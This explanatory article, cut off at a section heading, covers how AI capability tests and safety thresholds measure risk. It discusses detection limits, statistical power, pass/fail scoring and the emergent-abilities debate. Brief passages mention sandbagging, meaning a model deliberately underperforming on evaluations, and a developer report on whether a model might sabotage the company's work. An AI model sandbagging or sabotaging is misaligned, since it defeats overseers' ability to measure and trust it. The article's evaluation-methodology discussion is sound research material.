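# Measurement Sensitivity in AI Capability Evaluations and Thresholds

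## What capability evaluations and thresholds are

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do when testers draw out its best performance, rather than what it usually does. The companies that build the most advanced systems run these tests mainly in areas where a strong system could help cause grave harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. They then compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires some action, such as stricter safeguards against misuse, tighter protection of the model against theft, or a halt to its release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote its first policy based on such thresholds in September 2023. The policy was built around "if-then" commitments, under which the company introduces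 stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability.

The practice spread quickly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, found capability thresholds in the safety policies of nine of the twelve developers that had published one. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for "measurable" risk tiers. However, most thresholds describe in words what people could do in the world with a system's help, while tests produce numerical scores on tasks.

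### From a capability to a decision

A model is a trained program that takes in text or other data and produces output, usually text. An agent is a model together with software that lets it run commands, read files, and use the results to decide what to do next. Testers often use a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Each run at a task is an attempt. Because most models choose their output partly at random, the same system can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. Testers therefore work with a success probability, the chance that a given system completes a given task in one attempt.

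Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent can break into poorly defended computer networks. That ability is the underlying capability. The developer can't test the agent on every such network, so it builds 40 practice networks as a sample of the tasks the capability covers. The agent makes ten attempts at each network and succeeds in 60 of the 400 attempts, a score of 15%. Before the test, the developer chose 20% as its proxy cut-off, the test score that stands in for a capability threshold described in words. Because the agent scored below the cut-off, the developer decides to release it with ordinary safeguards.

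Every step in this invented case discards information. The score, for example, estimates the agent's average probability of success across the forty tasks, and very different agents can have the same average. One agent might always solve the same six networks and never the other thirty-four, while another might have a 15% chance on each, so both would average 15%. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts on each network would break into only 15% of them with the first agent and about 80% with the second.

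The sampled tasks may also represent the capability poorly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes this point about cyber tests. These typically use "capture the flag" exercises (puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string), which cover only limited aspects of a real attack. Developers also need a basis for choosing a cut-off such as the 20%. They can set it by the performance of human experts, on the reasoning that a novice who does much worse than an expert, even with the model's help, has not yet overcome the obstacle being tested. They can also calibrate it against more realistic simulations where those exist, or ask specialists and add a safety margin. The Forum counts the choice of a cut-off among the "most challenging aspects" of such tests, because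 it means turning a technical metric into a judgement about real-world risk.

### A threshold in words

Anthropic's best-known capability threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the version of the policy that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces, a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, such weapons. The policy gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, keeps most of that wording but covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

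No test directly measures what that sentence describes. It concerns a person using a model, so a test of the model alone leaves out the person. Measuring "help" requires comparing a group that has the system with a group that doesn't, and "significantly" has no number attached. "Create/obtain and deploy" covers a long series of steps, from acquiring materials to releasing an agent, and no lawful experiment can complete them. The people who would attempt it are also not available as test subjects.

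Developers therefore test substitutes, which can overstate or understate the danger. A laboratory study gives volunteers a clear goal, a bench and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. As the Frontier Model Forum observes, this removes obstacles and can make the danger look larger than it is. A narrower test can make it look smaller. For example, experts may believe that thinking up a new weapon is the hard part, but a model that does badly at this may still help with another step that nobody tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for analysis and argument instead, and adds that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

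Five kinds of assessment supply the material for such arguments:

- Question sets put written problems to the model and score the answers; the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, asks about knowledge that might interest someone planning an attack.
- Agent tasks give the system tools and a goal inside an isolated computing environment, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of test software.
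- Human trials compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources, and so measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it.
- Comparison with earlier models lets a developer infer that a new model is acceptable if it scores consistently below one that already proved safe enough to release.
- Expert judgement comes from specialists who probe the model by hand or interpret the results of other tests where direct evidence is thin.

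Time and money largely determine which of these a developer uses. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparisons on automated benchmarks take days and are often enough for a model well behind the leading ones. More detailed tests of specific dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Full simulations with human participants match the threshold's wording most closely, but developers run them least often because they take so much time and money. The Forum suggests running them periodically on representative models rather than for every release.

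Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and published decisions look more like judgements than measurements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report issued with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It also concludes that the model falls short of the next threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic holds this view "with some uncertainty", and it released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

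Scores rose again for the successor, Mythos 5.2. On a hard biology exercise, graders estimated that the work teams produced with the model's help would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model remained below the higher threshold. The newsletter writer thezvi, who quotes these figures in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but objected that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have changed it. The objection is fair, because there was no published cut-off connecting the scores to the decision.

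A threshold can be hard to apply even when it includes a number. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress and can plausibly attribute much of that doubling to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed the company's unredacted figures for the period to mid-July 2026 and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR thought it plausible that the company had already met the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met. By Zinner's account of the company's stock-market filing, it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had published its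 assessment that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, while calling that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend, but a reader who looked only at test results would not have expected the declaration.

### Missed capabilities and false alarms

A test can miss a capability that the system has, or raise a false alarm over one that it lacks. A test's detection rate is the chance that it flags a system that has crossed the threshold. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms. If the developer of the practice networks had set the cut-off at 10%, the agent that scored 15% would have triggered stricter safeguards, but so would some weaker agents that posed no danger.

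A false alarm about a capability can delay a model's release and burden users with unnecessary safeguards. Safeguards can interfere with legitimate work; for example, Anthropic acknowledges that its filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless cybersecurity requests. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may deliberately send too many models on to closer testing, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running additional tests.

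The case for that preference is strongest while a capability is weak. A weak capability produces occasional successes among many failures, so a short test will often record no successes, just as it would for a system without the capability. A test's detection limit is the smallest success probability it can pick up. False alarms are less likely at this stage, because a system that cannot do a hard task seldom appears to have done it, except through lucky guesses or scoring mistakes. A false alarm also prompts further tests that can correct it, whereas a clean result gives everyone a reason to stop looking, even if the test missed a capability. If the developer then publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back.

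Rare successes can also matter. An agent that breaks into a network once in a hundred attempts will probably look harmless in a test of twenty attempts, but a user who can run it ten thousand times should expect about a hundred break-ins. This problem fades as the capability grows, because a test is unlikely to miss a system that succeeds half the time. The question then becomes whether succeeding at the test tasks amounts to the danger named in the threshold.

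### Showing presence and ruling out

One genuine success proves that a system can do a task. To confirm that a success is genuine, the tester has to check that the scoring was right, that the system did not guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, and that the solution was not in the system's training data. A genuine success shows that the probability of success is above zero, even if the system fails every later attempt, but it gives little information about how high that probability is.

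A single failure is very weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. The agent in the earlier example, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of failing fifty independent attempts in a row, so a tester who saw fifty failures would not have good grounds to conclude that it can't do the task. More attempts lower that probability but never bring it to zero.

A system can also fail a test for reasons other than bad luck. The prompt may have been poor, or the system may have lacked a tool that a real user would give it. It may have refused to answer because of its safety training, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out of a system and what better prompting, tools or further training could draw out. Repeating the same attempt does not close this gap, so developers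 use other methods. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing special versions of a model with reduced refusals and sometimes extra training in the dangerous skill. It also advises testers to leave a margin for improvements in technique or to treat a result as valid for a limited time, since users may find better methods within months of a release.

Ruling out a capability means showing with stated confidence that a system is below a threshold, and doing so has become harder as systems have improved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model did not cross its threshold for AI research. But it also wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In addition to these assessments, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk that the model might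 sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Testers can rule out a danger indirectly by showing that the system lacks one ability the harmful act requires. For instance, a model that cannot guide a beginner through laboratory work might leave the beginner stuck, however much biology it knows. Testers then don't need to simulate the whole act, but the method depends on experts having picked an ability that is truly necessary. It can also fail if an attacker combines the model with another that has the missing ability.

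An evaluation can easily prove only that a model can do the tested task. If a model answers a hard virology question, it takes a further argument to show that it could help a person with a basic technical background produce a working weapon. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian press report on the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes the company as stuck on this problem in biology because the available tests could neither entirely rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one with certainty.

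## Sensitivity, resolution and detection limit

Whether a test can support a decision depends partly on how finely it measures. Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for this, and they apply to AI tests with little change. Most come from the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body run by eight international scientific and standards organisations.

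### Definitions from measurement science

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines sensitivity as the change in a reading divided by the corresponding change in the quantity being measured. Chemists can obtain it from the slope of a calibration curve, a graph of readings against known amounts, according to the entry *sensitivity of a measuring system* in the terminology of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). The slope may be steep in one part of the range and nearly flat in another.

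JCGM defines resolution as the smallest change in a quantity that causes a perceptible change in the reading. It can depend on noise and on the size of the quantity. In AI tests, noise usually limits it, so resolution here means the smallest difference in success probability that a test can distinguish.

JCGM defines the detection limit as the amount of a substance at which two errors are acceptably rare: claiming that the substance is present when it is absent, and claiming that it is absent when it is present. By default, the acceptable rate is 5% for each error.

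An evaluation might consist of 100 computer-security tasks drawn at random from a large pool. An agent attempts each task once, and its score is the percentage it completes. If further training improves the ability of two agents by the same amount, one agent's score might rise from 50 to 73, while a much weaker agent's score rises from 2 to 5. The test is therefore far more sensitive in the middle of its range than near the bottom.

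The score moves in steps of one point, but the test's resolution is much coarser. If an agent's true success probability is 50%, its score has a standard error (the typical distance between a measured value and the true one) of five points. The test can reliably tell this agent from a better one only if the better one succeeds at least about 69% of the time, so the resolution near the middle of the range is about 19 points.

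The detection limit depends on what a system with no ability would score. If no system can complete a task by luck, a single success shows some ability. On a test of 100 such tasks, an agent with a 3% chance of success on each task has about a 5% chance of failing them all, so the test's detection limit is about 3%.

Now suppose the tasks are multiple-choice questions with four options each, so that guessing earns 25 points on average. Medical laboratories have a similar problem, because a sample without the substance still gives a reading. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* describes a procedure in which the laboratory measures blank samples repeatedly and adds 1.65 standard deviations to the average, which gives the highest reading a blank is likely to produce. The laboratory then measures weak samples to find the smallest amount that reliably exceeds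 that reading. On the multiple-choice test, a guesser scores above 32 less than 5% of the time. A system needs a success probability of about 41% to exceed 32 in 95% of tests, which means knowing roughly a fifth of the answers. The test may well fail to distinguish a weaker system from a guesser.

Doctors use "sensitivity" to mean the detection rate. IUPAC warns against confusing this with the word's meaning in measurement. The difference matters because a developer can raise the detection rate by lowering the cut-off, without making the score respond more strongly to capability.

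Reliability means that a test gives consistent results when repeated, but AI researchers often use the word for the consistency of the agent being tested. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20. A test can measure this kind of inconsistency in an agent very precisely.

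A score is valid if it reflects the capability the tester cares about. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that must find a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent must understand that hidden objects still exist, but it may also fail because it forgets which wall to go to or can't navigate around it. Repeating the task a thousand times would measure the failure rate precisely without revealing the cause.

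### Why very hard tasks say little about weak systems

Sensitivity is a ratio of two changes, so it needs a scale on which changes in capability have a size. Skill at breaking into networks, for example, has no natural unit. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) covers such properties, which people can rank but whose differences have no defined meaning.

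Item response theory, which psychologists use to design tests, offers a way to build such a scale. It assigns each task a difficulty and each system an ability, both on the same scale. In the simplest version, the success probability depends only on the gap between them:

success probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic curve, a stretched S that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%, where ability equals difficulty.

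| Ability minus difficulty | Success probability | Tasks needed to match the precision of 100 tasks at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | about 1,400 |
| −3 | 4.7% | about 550 |
| −2 | 12% | about 240 |
| −1 | 27% | about 130 |
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| +1 | 73% | about 130 |
| +2 | 88% | about 240 |

The last column follows from the shape of the curve. When the success probability is p, the curve's slope is p(1 − p). The variance of a single pass/fail result, which measures its noise, is also p(1 − p). The information one attempt gives about ability is the slope squared divided by the variance, which is again p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.018 when p is 1.8%.

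Suppose a developer tests two weak agents, one unit of ability apart, on 100 tasks so hard that their success probabilities are 1.8% and 4.7%. The agents will complete about two and five tasks, and the weaker one will match or beat the stronger in roughly one test in six. If the developer instead uses tasks whose difficulty is halfway between the two abilities, the expected scores become 38 and 62, and the weaker agent will match or beat the stronger in fewer than one test in a thousand. A success on a very hard task is strong evidence of ability, but weak agents succeed so rarely that most of their attempts provide almost no information.

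Burden and colleagues saw the same flattening when they used a related model to estimate the navigation and vision abilities of 68 agents from a competition. The estimates were close to zero for agents that failed almost everything and at the top of the scale for those that passed almost everything. The model could identify some agents with similar scores but different strengths, but only among those in the middle.

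According to the same paper, item response theory estimates difficulty and ability relative to the group of systems tested, so adding new systems can change the values for the old ones. This is a weakness when much stronger models appear every few months. Burden and colleagues instead tied difficulty to features of the task, such as the size of the reward and the distance to it. The simple curve also assumes a single ability, whereas a real cyberattack draws on several.

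A developer can best tell whether a system is above or below a threshold by using tasks that a system at the threshold would complete about half the time. On harder tasks, a system just below the threshold would score nearly as low as one far below it, although such tasks may look more relevant to a catastrophe.

### Where the noise comes from

A score varies by chance for two reasons. The same agent may succeed or fail at the same task on different attempts, and a different sample of tasks might have been easier or harder. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, put both into one formula:

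variance of the score = (between-task variance + average within-task variance) / number of tasks

Between-task variance measures how much the agent's true success probability, p, varies across tasks. Within-task variance is the noise in the estimate for a single task, which equals p(1 − p) divided by the number of attempts. More attempts per task reduce only the within-task part, while more tasks reduce both. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

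Suppose an agent's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that it finds some tasks trivial and others almost impossible. The between-task variance is then 1/12, and the within-task variance for a single attempt averages 1/6. A developer who can afford 400 attempts could divide them in several ways:

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
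| 40 | 10 | 5.0 points |
| 80 | 5 | 3.8 points |
| 200 | 2 | 2.9 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

With only 20 tasks, even unlimited attempts at each would leave a standard error of 6.5 points. The developer could get the same precision from 60 tasks with a single attempt at each. Repeated attempts measure the agent's performance on the 20 tasks more precisely, but provide no information about the tasks the developer left out.

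Analysts can easily overlook this and count all 400 results as separate evidence. Milletarì and Kundu show the effect in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, using the same even spread. The standard error was 7.3 points when they kept track of which attempts belonged to which task, but only 2.5 points, almost three times too small, when they pooled the attempts. The average score was 48% either way, so the mistake could not have been detected from the score alone.

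The formula assumes that the tasks are an independent random sample from the population of interest. Developers often violate this assumption by writing tasks in families or choosing them because they look dangerous. Ten variants of one puzzle provide less information than ten independent tasks, and more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative selection. If the developer cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, the between-task part of the formula is unnecessary, and more attempts per task can make the error as small as the developer wants. Safety tests rarely meet this condition, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the benchmark.

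Comparisons between two models are more precise when both attempt the same tasks, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of the Qwen-3.8-27b model before and after further training, using office tasks built by Li and colleagues. On 104 hotel-booking tasks, the score rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. Because both versions attempted the same tasks, Milletarì and Kundu report a standard error of 1.1 points for the difference. If the versions had attempted separate sets of tasks, that standard error would have been about 4.8 points, and the improvement would have fallen just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

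That figure probably makes the improvement look more certain than it is. It is close to what random variation between attempts alone would produce, so it seems to describe these 104 tasks rather than booking tasks in general. The further training raised the observed success rate on 62 tasks and lowered it on 24. The gain on the tested tasks is clear, but its size on new tasks is less clear because another sample might contain a different mixture.

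### How many attempts a comparison takes

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two systems that are equal. Suppose one agent has a true success probability of 50% and another 60%, and a developer wants to know how many attempts are needed to tell them apart.

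For each agent, the variance of a single attempt is p(1 − p), which gives 0.25 and 0.24, or 0.49 together. To keep false alarms at 5%, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that mark 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. The number of attempts per agent is therefore about

2.8² × 0.49 / 0.10² = 384

A slightly more careful calculation gives 388, so about 390 attempts per agent is a reasonable working figure. The attempts have to be independent, which in practice means a new task for each one. Detecting a five-point difference, half as large, would take roughly four times as many attempts. Comparing one agent with a fixed cut-off takes about half as many attempts per agent as comparing two agents, because only one of the two numbers is uncertain.

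With 100 attempts each, the chance of detecting the ten-point difference falls to about 30%, and with 20 it is about 10%. If a developer reports "no significant difference from the previous model" after a test of that size, the result is very weak evidence that the models are similar, because the test would usually miss a considerable improvement.

Twenty tasks is a realistic size for a safety test when each task takes experts days to build. If an agent attempts each task once, the test can reliably distinguish a success probability of 50% only from one of about 88% or more. Its detection limit is about 14%, even if no agent can succeed by luck. An agent that would break into one network in ten has a 12% chance of completing none of the tasks.

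A cut-off in the middle of the range does not remove the problem. Suppose the developer takes four or more successes out of 20 as the sign that an agent's success probability has reached 20%. An agent whose true probability is 25% will fall short of four, and so be missed, in about 23% of tests. An agent at 10% will raise a false alarm in about 13% of tests. More attempts at the same tasks would help show which of them each agent can do. But if success probabilities vary as widely across tasks as in the earlier example, the average over the whole pool would remain uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

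### What a pass mark throws away

Much of this noise comes from recording each attempt as either a pass or a failure. An agent that gets through nine of the ten stages of a break-in has done much better than one that stops at the first, yet both are recorded as failures. Statisticians call converting a graded measurement into two classes "dichotomising", and they have studied its drawbacks for decades, mostly in psychology and medicine.

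*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) shows that if two related measurements both follow a bell curve, splitting one into two groups at its average reduces the correlation between them to 80% of its former size. In one example, a study of 80 people had a 78% chance of detecting a moderate correlation with the graded measurement, but only a 57% chance after the split. The graded measurement would have given the same 57% chance with 50 people, so the split was equivalent to discarding 38% of the data. For an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, a study would need 84 people with the graded measurement and 133 with the split one.

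The loss grows as the cut moves away from the average. At one standard deviation from the average, it is equivalent to discarding 55% of the data. Extending the same formula to a pass mark that only about 2% of attempts reach, a pass/fail score explains only 13% as much of the variation in a related quantity as the graded score would, compared with 64% for a cut at the average. A task that is too hard therefore has the same effect as a pass mark that is too high.

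These percentages are a guide and may not hold for any particular AI test. Cohen assumed normally distributed data and expected somewhat smaller losses in practice. AI agents' results may be distributed very differently, for instance if most attempts fail at the same obstacle.

Dividing a scale at a cut-off also changes which systems look alike. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give the example of four people spread along a scale, two on each side of the cut. The two nearest the cut are almost the same, but the split puts them in different classes and treats each as equal to someone much further away. A cut-off of 20% would likewise put models that score 19% and 21% in different classes, although the difference is too small to distinguish them on a test of 100 tasks.

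Dichotomising can even produce a spurious effect. In one of the simulated examples by MacCallum and colleagues, a variable had no effect once the analysis accounted for a related variable. After they split both variables at the median, the first appeared to have a statistically significant effect.

Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, also warn that researchers who try several cut-offs and keep the one with the most striking result will exaggerate the difference between the groups, perhaps considerably. A developer that sets its proxy cut-off after seeing a new model's scores runs a similar risk, and has a commercial interest in where the cut-off falls. Altman and Royston note that dividing a variable into four or five classes can preserve most of the information, so a scale need not be continuous to be much better than pass or fail.

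Two classes sometimes work better than a graded score. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* examines a scale of how well patients respond to lithium. In simulated data where ratings were reliable at only one end of the scale, a split near that end had more statistical power than the full range of scores. The same could happen with an AI test if graders agree on what a complete success looks like but disagree about how much credit to give a partial one.

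Most decisions still require a cut-off, because a developer either releases a model or does not. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer researchers, notes that decisions need categories but statistical analysis does not. A developer can likewise keep the graded results and their standard errors throughout the analysis and apply the cut-off only when it has to decide.

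## Pass/fail scores, graded scores and the dispute over sudden abilities

A pass mark can also make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Researchers have argued about this since they began comparing small and large versions of the same language model. Scores on most tasks improved gradually with model size, but on some they stayed near zero through several sizes and then rose sharply.

Adding three-digit numbers is a well-known case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, cites results in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called such skills "emergent abilities", which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack, that larger models have, and that nobody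 could have predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. Wei's list of them grew to 137.

The idea worried people concerned with safety because, if dangerous abilities arrive this way, one could appear in a model whose smaller predecessors had all looked harmless.

### How steady improvement can look sudden

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these leaps came from how researchers scored the answers. Most of the later debate responds to their argument.

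It starts from how language models produce text. A model writes in tokens, which are units of text such as a digit, a short word or part of a long one. At each position it gives every possible token a probability. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a low loss means that the model expected what came next. Many experiments have found that the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, and Schaeffer and colleagues take this as their starting premise. For illustration, they assume a power law:

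loss = (N / c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a negative number. The argument holds for any curve that falls smoothly.

Undoing the logarithm turns the loss into p, the probability that a given token is right:

p = e^(−loss)

As the loss falls towards zero, p rises smoothly towards 1, so there is still no leap at this stage. It comes from the scoring rule. Under exact match, an answer earns a point only if every token in it is right. If the answer has L tokens, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is p multiplied by itself L times:

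accuracy = p^L

A graded alternative is edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p. Leaving aside missing and surplus tokens, the expected number of errors is therefore:

edit distance = L(1 − p)

For answers of five tokens, the two scores compare as follows:

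| p | Accuracy (p^5) | Expected errors | Chance that a 100-question test records no correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 | almost none |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 | almost none |

Each row adds 0.2 to p and removes one expected error, but exact-match accuracy rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. The slope of p^5 is 81 times steeper at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.3, so exact match is far more sensitive to improvements in a strong model than in a weak one. Edit distance is equally sensitive at every value of p.

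Small tests make the effect worse. A tester with 100 questions would usually record no correct answers from the weakest model, and would probably report its ability as zero. The tester would need about 1,230 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues consider small tests a secondary cause of the apparent leaps. They also say that researchers often have results for only a few large models, which leaves gaps in the curve where it rises fastest.

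The three-digit sums fit this account fairly well. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy rose by about 22 points when model size roughly doubled, and by 50 points when it increased thirteenfold. On this reading, per-digit accuracy grew no faster with size among the larger models. Nobody had tested a model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

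The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not exactly true. For example, one forgotten carry can spoil several digits. When errors occur together like this, accuracy is higher than p^L. In the extreme case, where every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, accuracy equals p, and a graded score would show the same curve as exact match. The explanation therefore works best for tasks whose parts fail independently.

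### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement looked smooth, which is good evidence that the scoring rule shaped the curve. They then generated more questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

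Berti and colleagues object that the larger test is graphed on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest, and that the claimed match between formula and data comes without error bounds or statistical tests. The second objection is stronger. A rise of that size is compatible with the argument, since p^L itself predicts steep rises. The question is whether someone with good measurements of the small models could have predicted it, and four models are too few to show that convincingly.

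The wider evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Schaeffer and colleagues checked which metric was behind each claim in a hand-made list of claimed emergent abilities. More than 92% relied on either exact match or the multiple-choice grade, which awards a point when the model gives its highest probability to the correct option. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because widely used metrics would account for most of the claims whatever the cause. However, BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and the sudden improvements tended not to appear under the other metrics.

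Some of the claimed cases may also be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. That makes some 88,000 combinations, and a few would probably show a leap by chance.

The formula p^L can't explain a leap on multiple-choice questions, because the model makes only one choice. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute such leaps to a threshold in the scoring. On a question with two options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 49% scores zero, but at 51% it would score full marks. This explains a leap on one question, but a benchmark averages over many, so its score will leap only if models cross the threshold on many questions at about the same model size.

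To remove the step, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which meteorologists developed to grade forecasts. It squares the difference between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares. The total ranges from 0 for a model that is certain and right to 2 for one that is certain and wrong. They rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown sudden improvement, and the leaps disappeared. The comparison covered only four tasks, and Berti and colleagues note that one of them had shown no leap in the first place.

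Schaeffer and colleagues also created leaps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the networks appeared to acquire the skill suddenly. This shows that a pass mark can make smooth progress look like a leap, but not that it produced the leaps in language models. The researchers claim only that some reported cases look like artefacts, and they leave open the possibility that language models have other abilities that do emerge.

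### Turning points under graded scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, and compared them by training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb.

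The researchers repeated the analysis on the two sets of exam questions using graded scores. The probability that the model gave to the correct option showed the same turning point, but the Brier score began to improve before that point.

Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement did not reflect knowledge of the subject. A model that answers A to every four-option question with complete certainty is right a quarter of the time, and its Brier score averages 1.5. If it learns to give each option a 25% probability instead, its score halves to 0.75, although it still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Only scores below 0.75 beat guessing, and the models did not achieve such a score until their loss had fallen to the turning point.

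The same reasoning casts doubt on the LaMDA result. The values in the published graph are so low that Du and colleagues suspect Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the smooth curve mostly shows smaller models becoming less overconfident. Because the division is only inferred from a graph, this weakens the LaMDA evidence but does not overturn it.

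A graded score can also mislead if it ignores wrong answers. Earlier researchers found that the probability models gave to the text of correct answers rose smoothly during training. According to Du and colleagues, the probability of the wrong answers rose with it, and the two diverged only near the end. A score based only on the correct answers would have shown steady progress while the model was not yet learning the task.

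Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, with performance staying at the level of guessing and then rising gradually. A bend is less dramatic than a leap, but it still makes forecasting difficult, because even a suitable graded score gives no sign beforehand that improvement is coming. The value of 2.2 offers little help, since it depends on the training text and on how the developer divides text into tokens. The researchers also didn't try graded scores on the mathematical problems, where exact-match scoring might account for part of the flat stretch.

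Berti and colleagues report further cases. In one, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of web pages and invented biographies. As they enlarged the models or raised the share of biographies, the models went abruptly from learning few of the facts to learning many, and the change also appeared in the loss. In another, Jacob Steinhardt found a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation as measured by BLEU, a score that gives partial credit for matching runs of words. This second case is weaker because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, BLEU can itself change abruptly, dropping to zero when no run of four words matches.

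A smooth curve can even hide an abrupt change. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained one tiny model that switched quickly from producing fragments to whole words. This change was visible in the model's vocabulary but not in its loss.

### One training run or many

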